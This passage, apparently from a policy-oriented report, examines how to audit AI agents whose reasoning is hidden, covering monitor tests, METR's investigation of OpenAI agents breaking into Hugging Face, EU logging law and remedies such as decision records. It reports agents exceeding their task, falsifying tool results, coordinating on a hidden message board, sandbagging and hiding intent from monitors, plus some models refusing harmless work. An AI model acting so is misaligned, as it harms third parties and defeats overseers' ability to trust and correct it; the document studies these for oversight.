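These results come from one invented case. To measure how much hiding the reasoning costs across many tasks, researchers give another model, the monitor, different parts of the record and count how often it is right. OpenAI's system card for Astra compares three monitors:

| Monitor | What it reads besides the input | Who could run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|
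| CoT-only | The chain of thought | The provider |
| Action-only | Tool calls, tool results and replies | The provider and the shop |
| Full-context | The chain of thought, the tool calls and their results | The provider |

The second row is the shop's situation. OpenAI itself uses full-context monitoring on Astra's live traffic.

The card scores the monitors with a measure called g-mean². It is the product of two rates:

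g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of actual cases that the monitor detects, and the true negative rate is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that detects 90% of improper refunds and leaves alone 80% of proper ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. If 1 refund in 100 is improper, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time but scores 0, because its true positive rate is 0. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

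The score does not show how useful the alarms would be, because it does not reflect how rare improper refunds are. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a year, of which 100 are improper. The monitor that scored 0.72 would flag 90 of those, along with 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 proper ones. The shop's staff would have to read 2,070 cases to find the 90 improper refunds.

### How the tests work

OpenAI took most of its tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. In each test, a model does a task, the monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader's labels serve as the correct answers. The tests come in three kinds:

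- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

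In both the earlier study and OpenAI's new tests, monitors generally did better when the model wrote a longer chain of thought. Monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, also did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions. Baker and colleagues' experiment on cheating in software tasks had produced similar results.

The correct answers in these tests are uncertain. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that researchers often have to use rules of thumb to decide whether a model's output has the property being tested for, and that the resulting labelling errors make the scores less reliable.

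### Astra's scores fell for reasoning and rose for actions

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls non-adversarial conditions, meaning nobody tried to change the signals the monitors received. GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor for both.

Astra's CoT-only score was lower for most reasoning lengths, while its action-only score was consistently higher. A full-context monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions, and that score was also lower for most output lengths, so the clearer actions did not make up for the poorer reasoning.

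Most of the loss in the CoT-only score came from how little Astra writes. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed once OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. It remained on two others, one about destructive actions and the other a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". In both, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed independent of the intervention. An agent would be doing the same thing if a customer's annoyance swayed it but it wrote only about the faulty grinder.

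In the "Impossible Coding Tasks", where a model can succeed only by getting around a constraint, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described its own as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not regard it as proof of deliberate concealment.

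A higher action-only score ought to be good news for the shop, whose log is what an action-only monitor reads. OpenAI examined the five tests with especially large gains and found that only two showed a clear improvement:

| Test | Why the action-only score was higher for Astra | OpenAI's view |
|---|---|---|
| Patient Opinion | Its final answers mentioned the intervention more often | Clear improvement |
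| GPQA Encoded: science questions | The same | Clear improvement |
| ShadeArena: an ordinary task with a secret side task | It hid confidential figures less skilfully | No less intent to conceal |
| Confirmation Consent: asking before certain actions | The monitor missed two of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases | Not a meaningful gain |
| Impossible Coding Tasks | The monitor flagged more of GPT-5.6 Sol's innocent runs | Not a meaningful gain |

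In ShadeArena, both models smuggled the same quarterly figures into a conference report. Astra usually put them in encoded comments in the web page's code, where they were conspicuous. GPT-5.6 Sol used acrostics, captions and image metadata. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra was worse at hiding the figures.

The last two rows show how easily g-mean² can move without any change in the model under test. In a made-up test with ten actual cases, if the monitor misses two for one model and none for the other, the true positive rate is 0.8 for the first and 1 for the second, which makes the first model's score a fifth lower. The true negative rate can also make the score misleading. If the monitor detects 90% of each model's cheating, but clears 70% of one model's innocent runs and 90% of the other's, the scores are 0.63 and 0.81, although the monitor detects cheating equally well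 in both.

OpenAI attributes the gains in these two rows to long or suspicious-looking chains of thought that confused the monitor. That explanation does not fit an action-only monitor, which by the card's definition does not receive the chain of thought. The gains may still be meaningless, as OpenAI concludes.

The improvement on Patient Opinion came with a fall in the CoT-only score on the same test. The influence appeared less in Astra's reasoning and more in its final answers, which customers receive. If that pattern held for other tasks, a developer with an ordinary log could monitor Astra slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, two tests are weak evidence, and action-only monitoring remains the weakest of the three methods overall.

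### A record of execution or a record of thought

Some engineers don't regard the missing reasoning as a serious loss. *Agent Observability Without Logging Chain-of-Thought* argues that operators need to know which version ran, what evidence it received, what it proposed, why the policy allowed or denied it, and what the tool did. A chain of thought does not reliably provide this information. It may also expose sensitive data, seem to explain more than it does, and leave out the ordinary program code that carried out a payment. The post recommends replacing explanations the model makes up with fixed reason codes, such as "POLICY_DENIED" or "APPROVAL_EXPIRED", because operators can count codes and set alarms on them. The cause of a failure may also lie outside the model, in an expired password or a duplicate request.

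The experiments on faithfulness support much of this, since a sentence in the reasoning does not prove what caused a decision. A payment receipt, however, is good proof of a payment. Execution records are also enough to detect many serious kinds of misconduct. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for a monitor that sees only actions to flag them. When it instructed models to secretly sabotage a copy of its own systems, monitors that could read the actions detected far more sabotage than a monitor that read only the reasoning.

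But reason codes explain the software's decisions, not the model's. "POLICY_DENIED" explains why the shop's rules stopped a refund. When the rules allow the refund, the code only confirms that they did, and the model's judgement about the grinder remains unexplained.

The argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that misconduct can look like ordinary work. Korbak and colleagues want to monitor chains of thought for the intent to misbehave, in addition to using other safety methods. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Suppose a refund agent planned to split one large, unjustified refund into five small ones that each stay under the limit for human approval. The first would look like any other small refund in an action log. If the agent had written the plan down, a monitor could have stopped it before any money moved.

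Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to detect from actions, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then removed the instruction from the record and gave the record to the first stage of its general monitoring system, which flagged almost none of the sandbagging.

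When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, a specialised monitor that read only the reasoning still caught nearly all of the sandbagging by the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than 11% of Astra's. So the reasoning contained evidence of intent that the actions lacked, but Astra could withhold most of it when told to. OpenAI saw this withholding only under explicit instructions, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

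A refund agent that was deliberately too generous would resemble the sandbagging model more than the saboteur. Each approval would be an ordinary action within the agent's permissions, and the log would contain a correct lookup, a valid payment and a polite reply.

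## Who can obtain the raw reasoning after something goes wrong

If the shop suspected its agent of being generous on purpose, it would want to read the raw reasoning. With a scratchpad, it could open its own log and show it to an accountant, an outside expert or a court. With a closed model, it would have to ask the provider, which decides how long to keep a readable copy and, unless a court or regulator steps in, who may see it.

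People harmed by an agent are in an even weaker position. They may have no contract with the provider, or may not even know which provider to ask. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

### What Hugging Face could learn by itself

OpenAI had trained the models and ran the harness, so it held the record of what the agents did and wrote. Hugging Face had only its own server logs. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, date the attack to 11 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had been inside part of its production systems. According to the security company Elcomsoft, Hugging Face could not name the model behind the agent or its operator.

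Server logs can show which accounts an intruder used, what data it opened and when. Hugging Face knew enough to shut the agents out on 13 July. But some requests came from OpenAI's servers and others through a cloud sandbox that a third party had rented, so network addresses alone would have pointed to more than one company.

The agents also left false descriptions. One submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. Hugging Face could tell from the code that the label was false, but not what the agent was trying to achieve.

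OpenAI was slow to read the record it had. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that system was not running at the time.

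### What OpenAI let METR read

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions, which covered the agents' instructions, reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. It supplied two main sets of records:

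- a copy of an unauthorised message board on which the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and the raw chain of thought of a single agent

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data, so their findings depended on what OpenAI selected. The first 285 or so transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion. METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that this set covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for any use of the message board. METR learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

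METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the published version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased the others. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### What the raw reasoning added

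The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by using one particular flaw in a program. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents soon found another way to work out the flags, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions.

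An agent interested in the scorer and an agent interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts would both download private test data, so a log of downloads can't separate the two motives. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and often found the two motives hard to tell apart, so the ranking is less certain than these counts make it look.

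Other findings depended on the reasoning to different degrees:

| Finding | Could METR have established it without raw reasoning? |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Largely, from messages and actions |
| Most of the agents examined wanted to learn about the scorer | In part, from what they told one another |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Hardly; the instructions prove only that they had been told the rules |
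| A handful considered alerting a human, and none did | No, because they took no action |
| Agents falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts | Yes for the crude cases; subtler ones might have gone unnoticed |

On the third finding, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." No one could answer the equivalent question about the shop's refund policy from its log. METR often found statements like the agent's in the samples it checked, and ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did.

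The last row weakens an assumption behind every harness log, namely that the recorded tool results are genuine. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" after a pause returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately, and the agent's reasoning showed that it was testing a way to fake results. The agents hoped to deceive the scorer with such fakes, but METR found no sign that they tried to manipulate their chains of thought to do so. METR suspects this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train on the chains of thought. The raw reasoning could serve as a check on the tool log here only because the agents had not manipulated it.

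### What METR could not check

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the report calls HPIM, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted HPIM, so neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could run it. METR therefore could not test whether HPIM would still have joined the attack if a message or a stated reason had been different. METR's account of the agents' motives relies on what they wrote, which can leave out causes even when sincere. Henry similarly objects that the transcripts are "the system describing itself" and that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal computation.

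The investigators' access was also of limited use because they couldn't read most of the material themselves and had no reliable way to analyse it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. The work used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and its account of the falsely labelled code didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt said that the AI analysis often missed key details or was wrong.

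The agreed scope excluded several subjects, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse METR access next time. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

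### Standing access for outside evaluators

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to routinely examine the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

Two providers have since given outsiders longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have nearly the same access as its own staff, and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as partners.

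| | METR's investigation at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied, over six days | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Raw reasoning | Included | Probably included, as far as employees can read it | Depends on the agreed scope |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined material | Confidential information |
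| Control over publication | OpenAI reviewed several drafts | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request a delay |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic, which can't block its reports, and its investigators don't have to guess which records to request. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. The comparison with banking is limited because METR's powers come from an agreement with the company it examines, while a bank examiner's come from the law. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

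Neither arrangement is designed to settle a customer's dispute. An evaluator at Anthropic might find that a model tends to give in to angry customers, which would help the shop understand its problem. But the shop couldn't send the evaluator its encrypted block from 13 April and expect to get the readable text back.

### What the law requires companies to keep

*The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen US attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face break-in. Such an instruction can come too late for records that a company deletes after 30 days. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), US state AI safety laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

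The EU AI Act does require logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list includes systems for hiring and for judging a person's creditworthiness, but not for shop refunds. So suppose instead that an employer buys an agent that screens job applications, and that the agent's builder uses a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Act calls the builder the "provider" of the system and the employer its "deployer", which differs from how this account has used "provider" so far. Four articles matter here:

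| Article | What it requires | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The builder |
| 19 | Keep those logs for at least six months, as far as the builder controls them | The builder |
| 26 | Keep those logs for at least six months, as far as the employer controls them | The employer |
| 86 | Explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The employer, if an affected person asks |

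The Act as passed in 2024 had most of the high-risk rules starting on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since backed a delay to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act doesn't define "events", so it is arguable whether they include reasoning. Article 12 sets minimum contents for logs only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. These are all facts about what happened, which suggests that a log of inputs, tool calls and outputs would be enough. But under Article 12 the log is also meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and a written plan to break a rule would clearly do that. The wording could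 cover reasoning, but it is hard to read it as a requirement to log all of it.

Even if "events" is read broadly, Articles 19 and 26 cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company can't keep text that it never receives. If the builder's or the employer's software stores the encrypted blocks, the company arguably controls them and would have to keep them for six months, although it can't read them. The model's provider can read the reasoning, but these two articles place no duty on it merely for supplying the model, and its own retention period may end months before the six months are up.

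Article 86 has a similar gap, because it doesn't require the model's provider to hand over the original reasoning. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant could ask the employer for a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The employer could describe which documents the agent received, what criteria it was told to apply and whether a person reviewed the result, but might not know whether a two-year gap in the applicant's CV decided the matter. The employer could ask the model for an explanation, but that would be a new text with all the weaknesses of a reason invented after the decision.

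### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), a signatory must send a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, by the time a model reaches the market. The report must cover the model's evaluations, safety measures and any reviews by external evaluators. It must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can assess the results themselves. OpenAI has signed the full code.

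TNW points out that only inputs and outputs remain when a model stops putting its reasoning into text. If signatories count the chain of thought as output, the AI Office would get a few examples of raw reasoning from each evaluation. Those examples would come from tests, not from real incidents such as a disputed refund or a break-in.

Serious incidents have to be reported separately, but the Hugging Face case may not count as one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems and never adapted to models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only the last could plausibly apply. The Act's definition of a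 general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before release. HPIM was a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so any duty to report might depend on the 5% of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does accountability need the reasoning?

Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make models more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinise. They cite a series of incidents besides the one at Hugging Face. In one, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. In another, Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

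An agent might send the false tip because it believes the information, because it thinks the police website is part of a simulation, or because it wants to mislead the police. The message would be the same in each case. When people do harm, courts routinely distinguish between a mistake, carelessness and intent. An investigator who wanted to make a similar distinction for an agent would look first at its reasoning.

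The same text can be evidence of what the company could have known. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the company's models had been using improvised message boards since at least May. If the agents also wrote about these boards at the time, OpenAI's files contained a warning weeks before the attack. A company whose models write less down would hold fewer such warnings, leaving a court with less evidence.

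The best reply is that the law doesn't need to know what a model intended, because responsibility belongs to the people and companies that use it. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* disputes the idea of a rogue AI, and Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a camp of security sceptics who see the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary failure involving poorly isolated software, exposed credentials, excessive permissions and an irresponsible test. Investigators can establish such failures from configuration files, access logs and staff interviews, without reading the agents' reasoning.

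Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, similarly argues that courts and government agencies that use AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although AI can make this harder. Lawmakers could extend the principle to companies by holding a missing explanation against whoever chose to use the system. An employer that couldn't say why it had rejected an applicant would then lose the dispute. Employers would have a reason to demand better records from their suppliers, and courts wouldn't have to decide whether a chain of thought was faithful.

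This reply is convincing about who should pay. Hugging Face can show that OpenAI's agents broke in without proving what 700 agents wanted. The reply is weaker on prevention, because the right remedy depends on the motive. If the agents mainly wanted solutions, OpenAI could guard the solutions better. If they wanted to trick a scorer because their tasks were impossible, removing those tasks would do more good.

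Liability also works only if the liable company can act on it. The shop can be made to pay every refund the agent wrongly refused. But if only the provider can read why the agent refused, the shop can do little except add more human checks, change provider or stop using the agent.

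## Ways to make the record auditable again

The shop can recover part of what it lost. It can have the model write out its working in an ordinary tool call, run a model whose raw reasoning the shop can keep, check results instead of reasoning, or withhold a refund until the agent has filled in a record that software can check.

### Working written into a logged tool

A logged reasoning tool, like Anthropic's "think" tool, accepts text but does nothing with it. The harness stores the text as it would any other tool call. Developers gave up such tools because native reasoning produced better answers, so this remedy is practical only if models reason about as well in the tool as they do natively.

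*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) compared three conditions on closed models: no reasoning, native reasoning at a high setting, and reasoning written into a tool with native reasoning switched off. The tests were 80 competition mathematics problems, 100 hard programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many academic fields. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

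| Benchmark | Where the model reasoned | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nowhere | 72.5 | 42.5 | 25.0 | Not possible |
| | Native channel | 86.3 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| | Logged tool | 85.0 | 81.3 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nowhere | 24.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 | Not possible |
| | Native channel | 33.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
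| | Logged tool | 27.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Nowhere | 58.0 | 52.0 | 47.0 | Not possible |
| | Native channel | 83.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| | Logged tool | 82.0 | 77.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |

On the mathematics problems, the tool recovered about nine tenths of the gain from native reasoning, both for GPT-5.6 Sol (66.3 of 72.5 points) and for Claude Opus 4.8 (12.5 of 13.8). On the programming tasks, it recovered nearly all of the gain. The tool did worst with Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it added three points and native reasoning added nine, but with only 100 questions, the six-point gap could be due to chance.

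An old-fashioned scratchpad did much worse. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write its steps in its ordinary answer, its mathematics score rose only from 25.0% to 36.3%. The model mostly wrote a tidy solution for a reader, with headings and numbered cases, and little that looked like rough working. A developer who only puts the "Thought" line back into the prompt may therefore get a poor answer, even if the text is presentable.

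The tool didn't make the models write more. On mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 3,900 tokens with it, including the answer, compared with 5,500 of native reasoning. Using the tool lowers accuracy by a few points and requires at least one more call to the model, because the harness has to acknowledge the text before the model continues.

In the refund case, the shop's log could again contain "a grinder that stops is faulty". The shop could search for that sentence, remove an address from the surrounding text, or change the sentence and rerun the agent from that point.

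### Whether the tool contains the real working

Models might reason elsewhere and use the tool to write something that only looks like their reasoning. Luo and colleagues therefore tested two open-weight models, whose native reasoning they could read. On mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 30.5% without reasoning, 70.0% with native reasoning and 73.3% with the tool. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, 89.9% and 84.3% in the same three conditions.

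DeepSeek's tool text and native reasoning for the same problem scored 0.54 on a 0-to-1 scale of shared wording, compared with 0.61 for two separate runs of its native reasoning. For GLM-5.2, the scores were 0.47 and 0.59. The tool texts were about 40% longer than the native reasoning but contained a similar mix of planning, calculating and checking.

This resemblance is little evidence about causes, because native reasoning can omit them too. The accuracy figures are better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only a quarter of the mathematics problems without writing anything, so on most of the others it must have depended on the text in the tool. But a model can decide whether a grinder is faulty without writing anything, and could then write a justification in the tool. Luo and colleagues say they cannot tell, for closed models, whether the text reflects the internal reasoning or is only a useful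 stand-in for it.

GPT-6 Astra is a special case because developers can't switch off its native reasoning. Luo and colleagues used the lowest setting and checked how many hidden reasoning tokens OpenAI reported. With one description of the tool, Astra used an average of 14 hidden tokens per mathematics problem, and none on 94% of the problems. With another description, it used about 1,390 hidden tokens and fewer than 600 readable ones, and still got 97.5% of the answers right. A log from the second setup would contain plausible working for almost every problem but omit most of the reasoning, which was in the hidden tokens.

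The share of reasoning that was hidden grew when Luo and colleagues raised the setting. Of 47 hard problems, Astra solved only 18 without hidden reasoning at the high setting and 7 at the highest. Judging by the summaries, some of the hidden reasoning only arranged a finished solution, but some contained new derivations. An organization that relies on a reasoning tool should therefore store the hidden token count with the visible text and treat that text as incomplete whenever the count is above zero.

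Astra's tool text is also terse. To check a division, it wrote "verify420261 /1014161 yes", where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out the multiplication. Luo and colleagues gave the texts to other models to help them solve the same problems. Strong models lost little accuracy with Astra's text, but weaker ones sometimes gave a wrong answer even though the text contained the right one. These models were solving problems, not looking for misconduct, but a small, cheap model used to read the logs might also miss what they contain.

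The texts also differ in how many dead ends they record. Luo and colleagues divided each solution into steps and counted every return to an earlier step separately. The median count was 27 for Astra, 60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96 for Claude Opus 4.8. An auditor who wants to know which alternatives a model rejected will find fewer of them in Astra's text, whether Astra considered fewer or just wrote fewer down.

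The tool failed with the newest Claude models in the study. Claude Opus 5 refused to use it even for harmless mathematics, although it would explain its steps in an ordinary answer. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 rejected the setup as well. Luo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or Anthropic's surrounding software was responsible. They reported their findings to the security teams at OpenAI and Anthropic because competitors could use the same tool a shop uses for logging to collect training text. A shop can therefore rely on the tool only as long as its provider allows it.

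### A model whose reasoning the shop can keep

If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can show the raw reasoning to an accountant or a court without anyone's permission. It can also keep the exact version of the model that made the decision, have specialists examine the network's internal values, and rerun the case years later, when a closed provider may have retired its model.

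The shop then has to run the model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Holding them requires at least nine processors with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed to process messages. The shop could rent the machines instead of buying them, but the hosting company might then have access to the customers' messages and the model's reasoning about them.

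Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, though how far depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general capability index in the first part of 2026. The difference in index scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, which drew on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

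The larger gap on private tests suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because their makers train on material close to the published questions. For refunds, even a ten-month lag would hardly matter, since closed models were already handling customer-service cases in 2025. A company that defends networks against the latest attacks would find that lag much harder to accept.

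Owning the text doesn't make it faithful. The models in Young's experiment all had open weights, and none of them acknowledged every hint it followed. Future open models will probably also write down less of their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects evidence that models do more work without written steps as their base models get better at predicting text. The makers of open models pursue that improvement too. The shop can at least keep using an older model that writes more down, if it is good enough for the job.

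### Checking the result instead of the reasoning

Sometimes a result can be checked without the reasoning behind it. Software developers can test a program without knowing what its author was thinking, and an accountant can add up a column again. Mathematics has the strictest check of this kind.

In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics papers written by one of its models, some of them with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians often write such proofs in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose. Checking a proof in Lean works as follows:

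1. Someone writes the theorem as a precise statement in Lean.
2. The model writes a proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. It rejects the whole proof if one step fails, so a wrong sign can't slip through.
4. A person confirms that the formal statement means what the paper says in words.

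Once a proof has passed a sound kernel, the theorem is true no matter how the model found the proof. The model may have guessed, tried thousands of dead ends or reasoned in a shorthand that nobody can read. Even a deceptive model couldn't get a false theorem past the kernel. For this kind of work, encrypted reasoning hides how the model got the idea, but readers can still be certain of the result.

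The difficulty is stating exactly what counts as correct, and the method fails where that statement has gaps. The model Baker and colleagues studied passed its tests by ending the program before all of them had run. A program can also pass every test and still contain a harmful function that no test covers.

The shop's policy looks precise enough for a check like this. Let d be the number of days since delivery and let F be true if the product is faulty. Then the agent should approve a refund if

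(d ≤ 30) or (F and d ≤ 90).

For the coffee grinder, d = 41. The first condition fails and 41 ≤ 90 holds, so the formula reduces to F. Software can prove that the refund was right if the grinder was faulty, but it can't derive F from "sometimes it stops", because the policy has no rule on whether an occasional stop is a fault.

The shop could rewrite the policy so that any report of a device stopping counts as a fault. Software could then check nearly every such decision, but the shop would also refund every customer who had learned to say their device stopped. Having a technician test the returned grinder instead might show whether the refund was deserved, but not whether the agent had good grounds for it on 13 April. An agent that approved every request would also be right whenever the grinder turned out to be broken. Hiring decisions lack even this late check, because an employer never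 sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### A decision record that software can check

For decisions that rest on judgement, the shop can require the agent to state its grounds in a fixed form before it acts. Unlike a reason code, such a decision record contains the agent's own judgement and the evidence for it. The harness would refuse to pay the 180 euros until it had received something like this:

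```
action:      refund 180 euros, order 5512
rule:        returns policy, version 7, "Fault: 90 days"
evidence:    order lookup: delivered 3 March
             customer, 13 April: "sometimes it stops"
computed:    41 days since delivery
judgement:   a grinder that sometimes stops is faulty
against:     "much louder than I expected" suggests a change of mind
```

Most of these entries have a counterpart in the tool log or the customer's message, so ordinary code can check them:

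| Entry | What the harness checks | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The order exists, and the customer paid at least 180 euros for it | Wrong order or wrong sum |
| Rule | Version 7 was in force on 13 April and contains these words | An invented or outdated rule |
| Evidence | The date matches the lookup, and the quotation appears in the message | Invented facts |
| Computed | The two dates are 41 days apart | Miscalculation |
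| Judgement | Only that the entry isn't empty | None |
| Against | The quotation appears in the message | An invented objection |

The harness should check the evidence against the order system's own records as well as the agent's transcript, because METR found agents that had falsified tool results in their transcripts.

The judgement needs a different kind of check. The harness can send a second model only the rule and the cited evidence, without the rest of the customer's message, and ask whether the rule applies. If the second model agrees, the harness pays. Otherwise, an employee decides. This uses the same separation as selection-inference, so an irritated tone can't sway the second model unless it appears in the quoted words. It also improves on a "Thought" line, which the agent could write and then ignore, because the payment now depends on the record.

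The shop could also list every refund decision based on the words "sometimes it stops" and check whether the agent treated those cases alike. A customer who was refused a refund could read the record and point to a sentence the agent had overlooked.

The record requires additional tokens, a second model call and some staff time. If the shop pays 10,000 refunds a year and the second model disagrees in 3% of cases, employees have to decide 300 of them. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. The form also has to suit the decision. The "evidence" and "rule" fields are easy to fill in for a refund, but much harder for an agent's edit to a marketing text.

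The agent still chooses what to cite. If the customer's annoyance inclined it toward approval, it could cite a phrase that supports approval and leave out the rest. The "against" entry makes this a little harder, but an agent can fill it with a weak objection. Because the record is written for a reader, it is also subject to the pressure to look good that Korbak and colleagues describe for ordinary outputs. Staff can accidentally add to this pressure if they keep rewriting the prompt until fewer records fail the checks. The agent may then get better at filling in the form without getting better at judging complaints.

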